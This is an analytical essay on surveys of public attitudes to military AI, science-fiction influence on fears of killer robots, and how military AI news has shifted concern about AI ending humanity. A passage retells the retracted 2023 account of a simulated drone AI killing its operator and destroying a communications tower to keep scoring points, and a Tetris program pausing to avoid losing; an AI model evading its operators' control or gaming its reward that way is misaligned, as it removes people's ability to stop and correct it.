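For each extra point of perceived risk, support for military AI was 0.10 points higher. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The margin of error was about 0.02 points either way, too small for sampling error to explain the result. Support was also 0.45 points higher for each extra point of perceived benefits and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of hawkishness.

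Suppose two people match on everything in the model except perceived risk, where one averages 3 on the four statements and the other averages 6. The model predicts that the more worried person will rate military AI 0.30 points higher (3 × 0.10), for instance 5.2 instead of 4.9. The table shows the effect of the same three-point gap in other attitudes.

| Attitude on which one person scores three points higher | Difference in support, all six uses | Difference in support, autonomous lethal system |
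|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | +1.35 | +1.59 |
| Hawkishness | +0.51 | +0.27 |
| Risks of AI | +0.30 | +0.45 |
| Moral opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.03 | −0.39 |

The effect of perceived risk is small, but it is larger for the autonomous lethal system than for the six uses together. Someone one standard deviation above average in perceived risk, which usually means more worried than about five people in six, was 0.13 points more supportive of the six uses and 0.19 points more supportive of the autonomous lethal system. So harmless uses such as evacuation planning cannot explain the positive result.

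People who object to "killer robots" on principle support military AI as a whole almost as much as other people do, but they are clearly less supportive of the one system that kills by itself. In general, they do not object to armies using AI.

### Why worried people might be more supportive

Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is strategic necessity. A person may think AI is dangerous but expect other countries to use it in their armed forces anyway, and conclude that their own country needs it too. This fits Gallup's finding that Americans' support for autonomous weapons rose when the question included the premise that other nations would develop them first.

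Other results in the study fit the necessity explanation less well. If necessity drove support, people who doubted that international rules could keep the peace should have been more supportive of military AI. The researchers had predicted this too, but again they found the reverse. People with more confidence in the international order were more supportive. The effect of perceived risk was also fairly similar in all nine countries, though one might expect necessity to matter more in Taiwan or Finland than in Spain. In the explanation's favour, people in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI.

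The other explanation is that people who see great risks in AI also see it as powerful. This is plausible because someone who thinks AI is mostly hype will not agree with risk statements about it taking millions of jobs, swaying elections or threatening humanity, and will see little use for it in war either. A belief that AI works would then raise both scores. The regression accounts for perceived benefits, but those questions covered only economic growth, government planning, political parties and help with threats to humanity. They left out how good AI is at fighting, so the risk score could still reflect a belief in its military power.

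The second explanation seems better, though the researchers acknowledge that the survey cannot show which is right. If it is right, a high "AI risk" score partly reflects how capable the respondent thinks AI is. Someone who reads that AI can outperform experts may become both more afraid of AI and more convinced that the army needs it, without any deployment having influenced either view.

Survey habits could also explain some of these results. Some people tend to agree with any statement or choose high numbers on any scale, which would push most of the links in the study upwards. Two of the results that surprised the researchers, on AI risk and on the international order, are both positive, at 0.10. The averages for Taiwan look suspicious because respondents there agreed both that Taiwan should do everything possible to prevent attacks by expansionist states, including using military force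 (5.31), and that military force is never justified (5.48). They may, however, have had self-defence in mind for one statement and aggression for the other. Ipsos removed 1,388 respondents who rushed or gave the same answer down a whole list of questions, but that would catch only the extreme cases. A mild version of the habit could still produce an effect as small as 0.10.

### What the regression could hide

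The simple correlation between fear of AI and support for military AI could be negative even though the regression result is positive. The regression estimates the effect of perceived risk among people who see equal benefits in AI. But if people who fear AI usually see few benefits in it, they would be less supportive of military AI on average, because perceived benefits matter so much.

Which of the two measures is right depends on how the attitudes arise. If a general like or dislike of AI shapes people's views of both its benefits and its military uses, it makes sense to hold perceived benefits constant. If fear makes people stop seeing the benefits, holding perceived benefits constant removes part of the effect of fear.

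The supplement to *Beyond Killer Robots* gives neither the simple correlation between perceived risk and support nor separate results for the four risk statements. It does contain enough to set rough limits. Ignoring the weaker influences, the simple link between risk and support, in scale points per standard deviation of perceived risk, would be

0.13 + 0.63 × r,

where 0.63 is the effect of one standard deviation of perceived benefits and r is the correlation between perceived risks and perceived benefits. The link disappears if r is about −0.21 and turns negative below that. The supplement also reports a "variance inflation factor" of 1.18 for perceived risk, which implies that all the other attitudes and characteristics together explain only about 15% of the variation in it (1 − 1/1.18). The correlation r therefore cannot be stronger than about −0.39. At that limit the simple link would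 be around −0.12.

So a hidden negative link is possible, but it would be weak. A person one standard deviation more worried than average would be roughly an eighth of a point less supportive on a seven-point scale.

Controlling for moral opposition could hide even less of the effect of fear. Fear of AI might well lead people to object to lethal autonomy on principle, and the regression also leaves out any effect that fear has in this way. But moral opposition matters most for the autonomous lethal system, and even there its effect is −0.17 per standard deviation. Even if moral opposition were as strongly correlated with perceived risk as the supplement allows, leaving it out would lower the effect of risk only from 0.19 to about 0.12.

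The lack of results for individual statements is a bigger limitation. People who worry about existential threats might tend to oppose autonomous weapons while people who worry about jobs tend to support them, and the average of the four statements would not show this. However, respondents tended to answer the four statements similarly, which makes a sharp contrast less likely.

The result could also be an average over people who reason in opposite ways. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) criticizes most research on attitudes to AI for relying on regression, which estimates one average effect for everybody and cannot detect groups who combine the same worries differently. In a made-up example, 60% of people think "AI is dangerous, so we need it first", and each point of worry raises their support by 0.25. The other 40% think "AI is dangerous, so keep it away from weapons", and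 each point lowers their support by 0.125. The overall effect would be 0.10, as in the real study, even though fear would go with opposition in the second group, as the carry-over idea requires.

Comparing countries does not solve these problems. China had the lowest perceived risk and the highest support for military AI, while the UK had nearly the highest perceived risk and the lowest support, which fits the expected pattern. Germany is an exception, with the second-lowest perceived risk but below-average support. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

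### Worries that rise together

Asking people what they worry about gives different results from asking what they support. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 US adults that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated 16 possible concerns about AI, shown in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and by AI as a tool of authoritarian control. "Slaughterbots", the survey's name for autonomous weapons, ranked 6th. Gradually ceding control to AI ranked 7th, and superintelligence, an AI that drastically surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilization, ranked 13th. The suffering of AI systems ranked last by a clear margin.

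Travis M. warns that the order of neighbouring items means little, because with 403 Americans surveyed, the items' margins of error overlap. But the top three concerns clearly ranked above the bottom twelve, which include weapons, ceding control and superintelligence.

People who were more worried about one of the 16 concerns tended to be more worried about the others. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.48. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers, one dimension accounted for about half of all the variation. This restates the average correlation, because when 16 questions have an average correlation of 0.48, a single dimension will account for roughly (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variation.

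This pattern does not prove that fear of weapons increases fear of superintelligence, because it would also appear if neither fear affected the other. Suppose that each person has some general level of unease about AI, and that every answer reflects both this unease and thoughts about the particular topic. Uneasy people would then give higher ratings than relaxed people to drones, superintelligence, plagiarism and low-quality AI content alike. If general unease accounts for about half of the variation in each answer, the correlation between any two answers will be about 0.5, which is what the survey found. News of a drone strike could then make someone more worried about drones without changing their other 15 answers.

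The breadth of the pattern favours this explanation. If worry about weapons led people to worry about takeover, those two concerns should be more closely linked than weapons and, say, students secretly using AI for their essays. The average of 0.48 across all pairs of concerns, most of which have nothing to do with war, looks more like the result of a shared background attitude, though there could also be some extra link between weapons and takeover. A habit of choosing high or low numbers would also produce part of the pattern, since participants used the same scale 16 times in a row.

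The source of the general unease is less clear. Concern about slaughterbots was somewhat higher among people who described themselves as spiritual (a correlation of 0.25) and among women (0.17). Spirituality also correlated with concern about superintelligence (0.20) and about relationships with AI companions (0.21). But a dozen personal characteristics, including age, education, politics and self-reported knowledge of AI, together explained only 8% of the differences in overall concern. Fiction could be another shared cause of these concerns, since it has given many people the same picture of armed robots and rebellious machines.

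Other surveys have also found a general attitude toward AI. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Americans judged whether future advances in AI would be good or bad for jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. Their five answers were highly consistent (a reliability score of 0.92 out of 1), which implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between them. In the nine-country study, the best predictor of someone's opinion of military AI was whether they thought AI was good for society.

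This seems to conflict with *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies which concluded that attitudes depend heavily on where people encounter AI. People are more favourable when AI seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in security. But both findings can be true. For example, three people might rate medical AI 7, 5 and 3 and armed drones 5, 3 and 1. All three rate drones two points lower, so the use of AI matters. Yet their ratings are perfectly correlated, because the person who likes AI most in one use also likes it most in the other.

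Biały and colleagues also note that hardly any of the empirical studies they reviewed covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people in every area. Researchers have asked the public about AI in hospitals, schools and self-driving cars far more often than about the kind of system that could take over.

The correlations in the Clearer Thinking survey are also compatible with the nine-country result. The survey appears to show that fears go together and the nine-country result that fear goes with support, but people can worry about a weapon without opposing it. Someone can fear autonomous drones and still want their own army to have them, as many people have felt about nuclear weapons. The link between the two worries is more relevant to the claim that military AI raises fear of a takeover. That link exists, but general unease explains most of it, regardless of military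 events.

### A test with longer descriptions

The Clearer Thinking survey included an experiment. Travis M. reports that 200 randomly chosen participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the other 203 also read a longer text with examples. The longer text on slaughterbots said that the concern was "not just hypothetical", that armies were already using autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine, and that swarms might one day enter cities. The text on superintelligence explained why such a system might resist anyone who tried to stop it.

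Average concern was 0.14 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, among those who read the longer texts. The difference was not statistically significant, and Travis M. concludes that the extra information did not affect how concerned people were.

That conclusion is too strong. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.85, a reasonable guess for this scale, a survey of this size would have a good chance of detecting a true difference only if it were about 0.24 or larger. It would usually miss a real effect of 0.14. The result does make a big effect unlikely, such as a rise of half a point.

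The test is also weak evidence about the effect of deployment. The 0.14 is an average over all 16 concerns, and participants read about Ukraine alongside deepfakes, lost jobs and chatbot romances. Even the group given short definitions read that slaughterbots raise the danger of "large-scale, unchecked lethal force", so both groups had been given cause for alarm. Three-quarters of participants said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI, so they may already have known about the drones in Ukraine. The result is consistent with the idea that brief reminders of military AI barely change the views of people whose attitudes are already settled, but the experiment was not designed to test that idea.

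### Weapons and system failure in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in June 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Each participant considered five problems, drawn at random from a list of 13 that included weapons and catastrophic AI failures. Participants judged how likely each problem was to affect many people within ten years and how important it was for governments and companies to manage it.

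On average, participants put the chance that autonomous weapons would affect many people around the world at 62%, and the chance of a critical failure of AI systems at 58%. They rated the importance of autonomous weapons at 2.58 out of 3, behind only data privacy and cyber attacks, and that of system failure at 2.47, the lowest of the 13 issues. The gap is narrow, since people rated everything as important, but it is still odd because the question about system failure described accidents in military or infrastructure systems that could kill a tenth of humanity or more. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that people gave lower importance ratings to dangers they thought improbable.

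The low rating for an AI catastrophe suggests that Americans in 2018 did not think of autonomous weapons mainly as a route to one, or they would have rated the catastrophe more highly. This evidence is weak, because each participant rated only five of the 13 problems. About one in eight rated both autonomous weapons and an AI catastrophe, so the averages mostly compare different people.

Participants also thought autonomous weapons were 7.6 percentage points more likely to affect many people worldwide than in the United States, by far the largest such gap for any of the problems. They saw these weapons largely as a danger to people elsewhere. An AI takeover would affect everyone, and it is hard to see how worry about distant battlefields would by itself lead to fear of a takeover.

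Respondents did not seem troubled by the military's involvement. About 49% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI in the public's interest, about the same as for university researchers (50%) and more than for technology companies (44%). Attitudes to present and future AI were closely linked. Support for developing AI had a correlation of 0.61 with support for developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person, which also suggests that one general attitude influenced both answers.

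Zhang and Dafoe also ran an experiment on whether alarm about AI would reduce support for its military use. All participants read that analysts saw the beginnings of an AI arms race between the United States and China, and some also read a short news article. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if that made the race worse. An article that quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war lowered support. Another article with the same warning, which quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people and not to destroy civilization, had no detectable effect.

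## Science fiction and the label "killer robots"

People may have learned to fear both military AI and losing control of AI from films rather than from anything real armies have done. In the *Terminator* films, humans give a military computer called Skynet control of their weapons, and it decides within a microsecond to exterminate humanity. Stuff's *Should AI be able to give a kill order* (March 2026) still opened its discussion of military AI with Skynet. Anyone who knows the story can connect military AI with a machine uprising without any news from a battlefield. Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons, wonders in a passage quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) whether we would fear such machines at all if James Cameron had never made the films.

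If fiction is the main source of the fear, people should become more hostile to autonomous weapons when a word or question reminds them of science fiction films. People who watch a lot of science fiction should be more hostile than those who avoid it, and people in countries with friendlier fictional robots should be less afraid. The fear should also have existed before armies had many autonomous weapons, and it should hardly change as they acquire more.

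### The label and the film questions

Charli Carpenter tested how wording affected people's answers in 2013, shortly after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter* has the fullest account. YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Half read about "lethal robots" and the other half about "robotic weapons". YouGov also asked whether they supported the campaign for a ban. Half saw the campaign's real name, and the other half read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons".

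The wording made almost no difference to either answer. Across both versions, a small majority opposed the weapons, and 53% supported the campaign. Carpenter concluded on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that people fear killer robots because the machines are scary, whatever they are called.

The experiment rules out a large effect of the label. With 500 people in each group and opinion split about evenly, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points, and a survey of this size can reliably detect only a true effect of nearly nine points or more. It would miss a true effect of four points about three times in four. The contrast in the first question was also mild, since "robotic weapons" already brings robots to mind. In the second question, the label could have frightened some people into supporting the campaign and persuaded others that it was silly, so that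 the two effects cancelled out.

Carpenter and Kevin Young, another political scientist, later tested whether the films themselves affected opinion. They published the study in 2018 and describe it on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they had the films freshly in mind, and half answered them afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the label "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the difference was greater among those who had answered the film questions first.

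The two experiments probably used the same 1,000 people. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter dates the survey with the film questions to May 2013, which matches the date of the label experiment. The finding that the label has no effect therefore appears to rest on one sample, analysed twice. The 2014 article also reported that film viewing had no significant effect on people's opinions. The later result may differ because the researchers looked at how much science fiction people had seen. So many people have seen *The Terminator* that asking about it reveals little about them, whereas asking about a long list of films identifies enthusiasts.

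Enthusiasts' greater opposition is hard to interpret because they choose to watch science fiction. People who already worry about technology may enjoy films that share their worry. Fans may also know more about robots, and in the 2013 survey opposition was highest among well-informed and highly educated people and those with military ties. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because the reminder was randomly assigned. It suggests that, at least for fans, thinking about films changes how they answer a question about weapons.

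Even so, the result for fans is uncertain. If they made up a fifth of the sample, or about 100 people with the reminder and 100 without, chance alone could separate the two groups by 14 points, and only a true effect of around 20 points would show up reliably. An effect found in a subgroup but not in the whole sample is also more likely to be a fluke, because researchers can check many subgroups.

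A more basic difficulty is that people in 2013 already knew about killer robots. *The Terminator* was 29 years old, and its images were familiar to many people who had never seen it. If everyone already associates armed machines with Skynet, the label "killer robots" adds nothing, and the experiment will find no effect even if films created the fear. Carpenter and Young tested whether one more reminder matters. To test the effect of a lifetime of films, they would have needed participants who had never encountered the idea.

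Fiction can change political attitudes in experiments. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found in three experiments that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical and even violent political action. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the stories did not reduce trust in politics. A film could therefore plausibly affect opinions of autonomous weapons, but the effect may not be the one people expect.

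Fear of armed robots may also influence which stories people cite. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, points out that American film and television offer many kinds of armed robot, including benign ones such as the machine in *Terminator 2* that protects a boy and follows his orders. Carpenter suspects that the uprising became the story everybody cites because people were already uneasy about machines that kill. On this view, the films give people a way to express the fear but did not cause it.

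In 2013, opponents writing in their own words mostly said that machines lack human judgement, and only a few mentioned science fiction. One undecided person, however, worried about "the terminator in real life".

None of this research measured fear of an AI takeover. Carpenter and Young asked about weapons, so a reminder of Skynet could have made people more afraid of AI in general without their results showing it.

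### Why a weapon suggests a revolt

The way stories about AI pair hopes with fears might explain why weapons in particular make people think of an uprising. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their themes into four pairs, each a hope and its accompanying fear. The hope of a life without work, for instance, comes with the fear of becoming redundant. The pair most relevant to weapons is "dominance", the hope that AI will give us power over others, and "uprising", the fear that it will turn against us. Which of the two a story is about depends on whether people keep control of the AI.

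A general wants a weapon that is stronger than the enemy, acts without waiting for orders and is hard to switch off. The same features would make it dangerous if it changed sides. A writer who wants a household robot to conquer the world must first explain how it became powerful, whereas an armed robot is powerful from the start and only has to change sides.

This is a good account of why the plot is easy to write and to believe, but it explains much less about machines. A missile that finds its target more accurately is more useful to its owner but no closer to having aims of its own. In the drone experiment, most people accepted an autonomous weapon once it made fewer mistakes, which suggests that the public can often distinguish a more accurate weapon from one with its own aims.

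In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 members of the British public about all eight hopes and fears. Respondents who had heard of AI said whether they had come across each idea, then rated it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and from unlikely to likely. They counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited. The table includes the fear of redundancy, the most familiar idea and one of the two that concerned the most people.

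| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Think it likely | Think it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance: smarter weapons might strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising: computers might become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Obsolescence: we might rely too much on machines, which replace us | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |

The survey presented smarter weapons as a hope, yet twice as many people were concerned as excited. Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents saw the danger that came with the promised benefit. They also mention simpler reasons, such as ethical objections to machines that kill or the feeling that "our" military is not really ours. A person could be alarmed for any of these reasons without imagining that machines would revolt.

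More people had heard of the uprising than of smarter weapons, but fewer thought it likely. This fits poorly with the idea that people believe what stories have made familiar. It also means that at least 12% of respondents expected smarter weapons but did not rate it likely that computers would become more powerful than people, which a takeover would require. Even the 30% who did think this likely may not have had a takeover in mind, because the wording does not specify a rebellion and would also cover a computer that outperforms people at most tasks.

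To show that the public recognizes the pairs, Cave and colleagues note that each hope is about as well known as its matching fear. This is true of three pairs, where the gaps are two to six percentage points, but dominance and uprising are 14 points apart. Percentages for the whole sample also cannot show whether the same people connect the hope with the fear.

There are other reasons to doubt that films are the main source. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction in their own words, and two of them named *The Terminator*, although a quarter of those who described AI talked about robots. British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with the *Terminator* robot, and the researchers expected the tabloids to reach people with lower incomes and less education. But these people were less likely than better-off respondents to have heard of the uprising (39% against 47%). Women were also less likely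 than men to have heard of it (39% against 48%). Yet in the Clearer Thinking survey of Americans, women were somewhat more worried than men about autonomous weapons. The two surveys covered different countries and years, but if familiarity with the story produced the worry, one would expect the opposite pattern.

British anxiety about AI remains high and still centres on work. In a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 people, reported by Euronews (2026), seven in ten worried about the economic effects of job losses. The wording of polls can substantially increase the apparent fear of killer robots. According to IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator*, 62% of 2,000 Britons thought such robots likely. The pollsters had first reminded them of films in which robots malfunction and kill people, and then asked how far away the technology was, which assumed that it would arrive.

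### Stories in France, India, Japan and the United States

For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) used YouGov to survey just over 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. Respondents read short descriptions of four stories about AI in war and said which they knew and which had most influenced their thinking. The stories were about dominance, uprising, machines that raise doubts about what it means to be human, and machines as companions or guardians.

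In all four countries, people most often said that stories about dominance had influenced them. Stories about uprising came next, except in Japan, where they had little influence and 34% of people said that none of the stories had affected them. When respondents described their concerns in their own words, many feared that the wrong people would use AI for bad purposes, or that the technology would malfunction. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator image "might be less influential than widely assumed".

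The result for dominance is less clear than it looks. Respondents read that smart weapons can be used "to both attack and protect the humans which created them". A weapon that attacks its creators fits the uprising story, so some people who chose dominance may have had an uprising in mind. The question also asked people to identify what had shaped their own opinions, which most people do badly. In the United States, 51% said that popular culture had influenced their views on regulating these weapons, but when the next question asked how, 42% said they did not know. In France, the figures were 39% and 58%. The researchers describe the study as interpretive and do not claim that it shows cause and effect.

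The differences between countries fit the fiction hypothesis poorly, because a country's robot stories seem a poor guide to how its people feel about robot weapons. Indians and Americans knew the four stories best, and only 9% of Indians said none had influenced them. More than a quarter of Indians named films or other works of their own, including *Robot* and *Ra.One*, which resemble Western uprising stories. Yet India is the country where Ipsos found majority support for autonomous weapons. Japan has a famous tradition of friendly robots such as Astro Boy, who fights for peace, but most Japanese respondents who gave an opinion disliked AI weapons. Some wrote simply that they were against war. With only four countries, many other things could explain the pattern, including Japan's pacifism and India's tense borders.

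Some respondents feared a loss of control over AI, most noticeably in France. One wrote that the creators of AI would "no longer be masters of what they have created". The survey had just described an uprising to everyone, so these answers show that people find the idea meaningful, but not how often they would think of it unprompted.

### What people imagine and what they expect

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) designed their interviews to distinguish between knowing a story and believing it. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in science or engineering courses, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Each student described the worst and best futures with AI and robots they could imagine, without considering how likely either was. The interviewers separately asked what the students expected to happen.

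The students easily imagined bad futures, and they drew them from films. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, and for many the first image that came to mind was from *The Terminator*. Some described a whole future just by naming a film. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them referred to it anyway. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt influenced by it, which supports the suspicion that researchers cannot find participants for an experiment who have not been influenced by the story.

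The students were much calmer about what they expected to happen. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Students typically thought the films exaggerate a real problem, and many placed the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. A few became more positive about AI because they found the films so relentlessly negative.

The sample is small, young and educated, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the distinction is still useful. Someone who says "Terminator" when a pollster mentions military AI may be predicting a takeover, or may equally be using the only image they have. Fiction seems to strongly influence how people picture the danger and to have less effect on how likely they think it is.

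The students interviewed after the release of ChatGPT relied less on films and more on their own experience with AI. Some found this reassuring because the films looked exaggerated next to the real systems. Others wondered what would come next if a program could already talk so fluently. Both reactions suggest that direct experience with AI can replace fiction as a basis for people's expectations.

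Fiction and real deployments could also combine to increase fear, because the Skynet plot gives people a way to connect one armed drone to AI in general. News of a drone strike might then frighten people who think in terms of that plot but not others. Science-fiction fans' stronger reaction to the film questions is consistent with this. A survey experiment about a real deployment could test the idea by comparing fans with everyone else.

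### The dispute over the campaign's name

Critics accuse the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of exploiting these films. Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes in 2013 that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" to simplify complex legal, moral and technical issues. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who favours developing autonomous weapons, complained of "pathos" and "hype" at a UN meeting in Geneva in 2014. Their worry is serious because, if autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than soldiers, a ban driven by fear of a film villain could lead to more civilian deaths.

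Carpenter, who is openly sympathetic to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, interviewed its leaders and attended its events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). In Carpenter's account for Good Authority, journalists were already using *Terminator* references in 2007, six years before the campaign existed. Established disarmament groups at first refused to take up the issue because they feared people would dismiss it as science fiction. When they did take it up, they adopted the mocking name "killer robots" so that nobody could use it against them. The campaign said in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator, and its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. In Geneva, the weapons' defenders, not the campaign, brought up science fiction.

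The campaigners' legal arguments do not depend on films, and the 2013 experiment found no sign that their label frightens people who are already answering a question about the weapons. But the experiment cannot show that campaigners are "channeling popular concern" rather than manufacturing it, as Carpenter claims. Campaigners chose the name largely to attract journalists, and Carpenter thinks it worked. A catchy name can spread alarm by making more people aware of the weapons, and a survey that asks every respondent about them cannot detect that effect.

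The imagery may also lose the campaign some support. A reader of Carpenter's blog objected that comic-book language makes it easier for opponents to belittle the issue, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect that people dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like film plots. E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots* observes that defenders of autonomous weapons initially dismissed the fears as science fiction and now say that the weapons are inevitable.

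## How news about military AI has affected opinion

In June 2023, many people believed for a day or two that a small version of the Skynet plot had come true. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told a London conference about a drone that attacked its own side. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* quotes the talk at length. In Hamilton's account, the Air Force was training an AI system in a simulation to destroy surface-to-air missiles. The system scored points for each missile it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes told it to hold fire, so it killed the operator. When the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give orders.

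The simulation never took place. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, had published a summary of the talk, and a screenshot of it spread on social media before some news outlets reported the story. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023). The Air Force denied ever running such a simulation. Hamilton still thought the outcome plausible, and said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realize that.

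### Testing the effect of the drone story

The story involves both meanings of loss of control. A drone that kills its operator is one weapon out of control, but Hamilton's reason, that the system may score more points if nobody can stop it, applies to any AI trained to score points. The same reason is often given for why an advanced AI might resist correction. Experts doubted that a drone would behave this way. Paul Scharre told DefenseScoop that learning systems often do surprising things, but usually by taking their instructions too literally. One program that learned to play Tetris paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

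Of all military stories, this one would be expected to do the most to make people fear an AI takeover. It was not based on a real deployment, so any effect on opinion would have come from the story itself rather than from something an army did.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, happened to be polling Americans on 2 and 3 June, while the story was spreading. It asked how much they worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives, as it had in April. Between the two polls, the share who answered "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who answered "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen American from June would have had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50% means no difference.

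This is a poor test of the drone story's effect, because some respondents cannot yet have heard the story and the question concerned daily life. The poll also covered a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the Center for AI Safety had published days before, so even the slight rise may have had nothing to do with the drone story.

Two other figures from the same two polls differ sharply, but the change in the question's format is a much better explanation than the news. In April, 66% of Americans thought it "not at all likely" that AI would cause human extinction, while in June half put the chance at 15% or more. Between the polls, Rethink Priorities had switched from offering a choice of phrases to asking for a percentage, and had added a deadline of 2100.

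In a longer series of polls, YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In early April 2023, two months before the story, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. On 20 November, 43% of 1,989 adults were. Chance alone could produce a gap of about three points between these polls, so the fall may not reflect a real change in opinion. But the story is unlikely to have caused a lasting rise of any size unless something else cancelled it out. The two polls would not have detected a scare that lasted only a few weeks.

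Fear of AI may have increased interest in the drone story more than the story increased fear of AI. Scharre thought that a year earlier the story might have interested only a few people who follow military AI. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University and former naval officer, suggested that anxiety about generative AI had amplified it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the story confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military, and that the retraction made no difference to them. These are impressions, but they fit the polls. In social amplification terms, the story had high signal value because many people were already looking for warning signs about AI.

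The coverage linked the story to an AI takeover. South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* reported the colonel's correction and included a video headlined "What if robots took over the world?"

### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Reports of real military AI have not described machines rebelling against their operators. In Ukraine, software can keep a small attack drone on its target after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. New Scientist reported in October 2023 that some Ukrainian drones had attacked Russian forces without an operator. When Ukraine raided Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, its security service said that some drones had lost their signal and used AI to complete their missions along planned routes. A reader might fear that such a drone will hit the wrong target, but in these accounts the drones did what their makers wanted.

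The reports from Gaza raised a different worry, that humans were approving attacks without really deciding on them. In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazines they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. According to the magazines' account, people chose to rely on the program and could have stopped doing so.

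AI also reportedly helped US forces to find and rank targets in the strikes on Iran that began at the end of February 2026.

A good test would be to ask the public the same question about losing control of AI shortly before and after each of these reports. The YouGov series is a rough substitute, since its polls happen to fall on either side of them. The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing publisher that reported YouGov's results, the two 2025 figures from YouGov (2025), and the latest from YouGov (2026).

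| Date of poll | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Military AI in the news since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | (first poll) |
| November 2023 | 43% | The false drone story; Ukrainian drones reported to attack without an operator |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | Israel's targeting programs |
| March 2025 | 37% | None of these cases |
| June 2025 | 43% | Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases |
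| March–April 2026 | 45% | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic; US strikes on Iran |

Concern fell by seven points over the year in which the reports about Gaza appeared, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. If the reports had made the public more afraid, concern should have risen. They may still have alarmed some people while something else reassured more, but they cannot have had a large and lasting effect on the public unless the reassuring effect was also large.

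The rise between March and June 2025 fits the claim better, since the Ukrainian raid took place four weeks before the June poll. However, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively was already rising before the raid, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025. It reached 47% in June, but the figures don't show whether drones contributed to that later increase.

Concern about the end of the human race is not quite the same as fear of an AI takeover. A person could also imagine people using AI to make a plague, or a faulty warning system starting a nuclear war. The possibility of nuclear war makes the question more sensitive to military news than a question about takeover would be, so it is more notable that concern was no higher in April 2026 than three years earlier. The series has other weaknesses. The April 2023 poll had only three questions, while the later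 surveys were long and covered only US citizens. People may answer differently after twenty questions about AI than after two.

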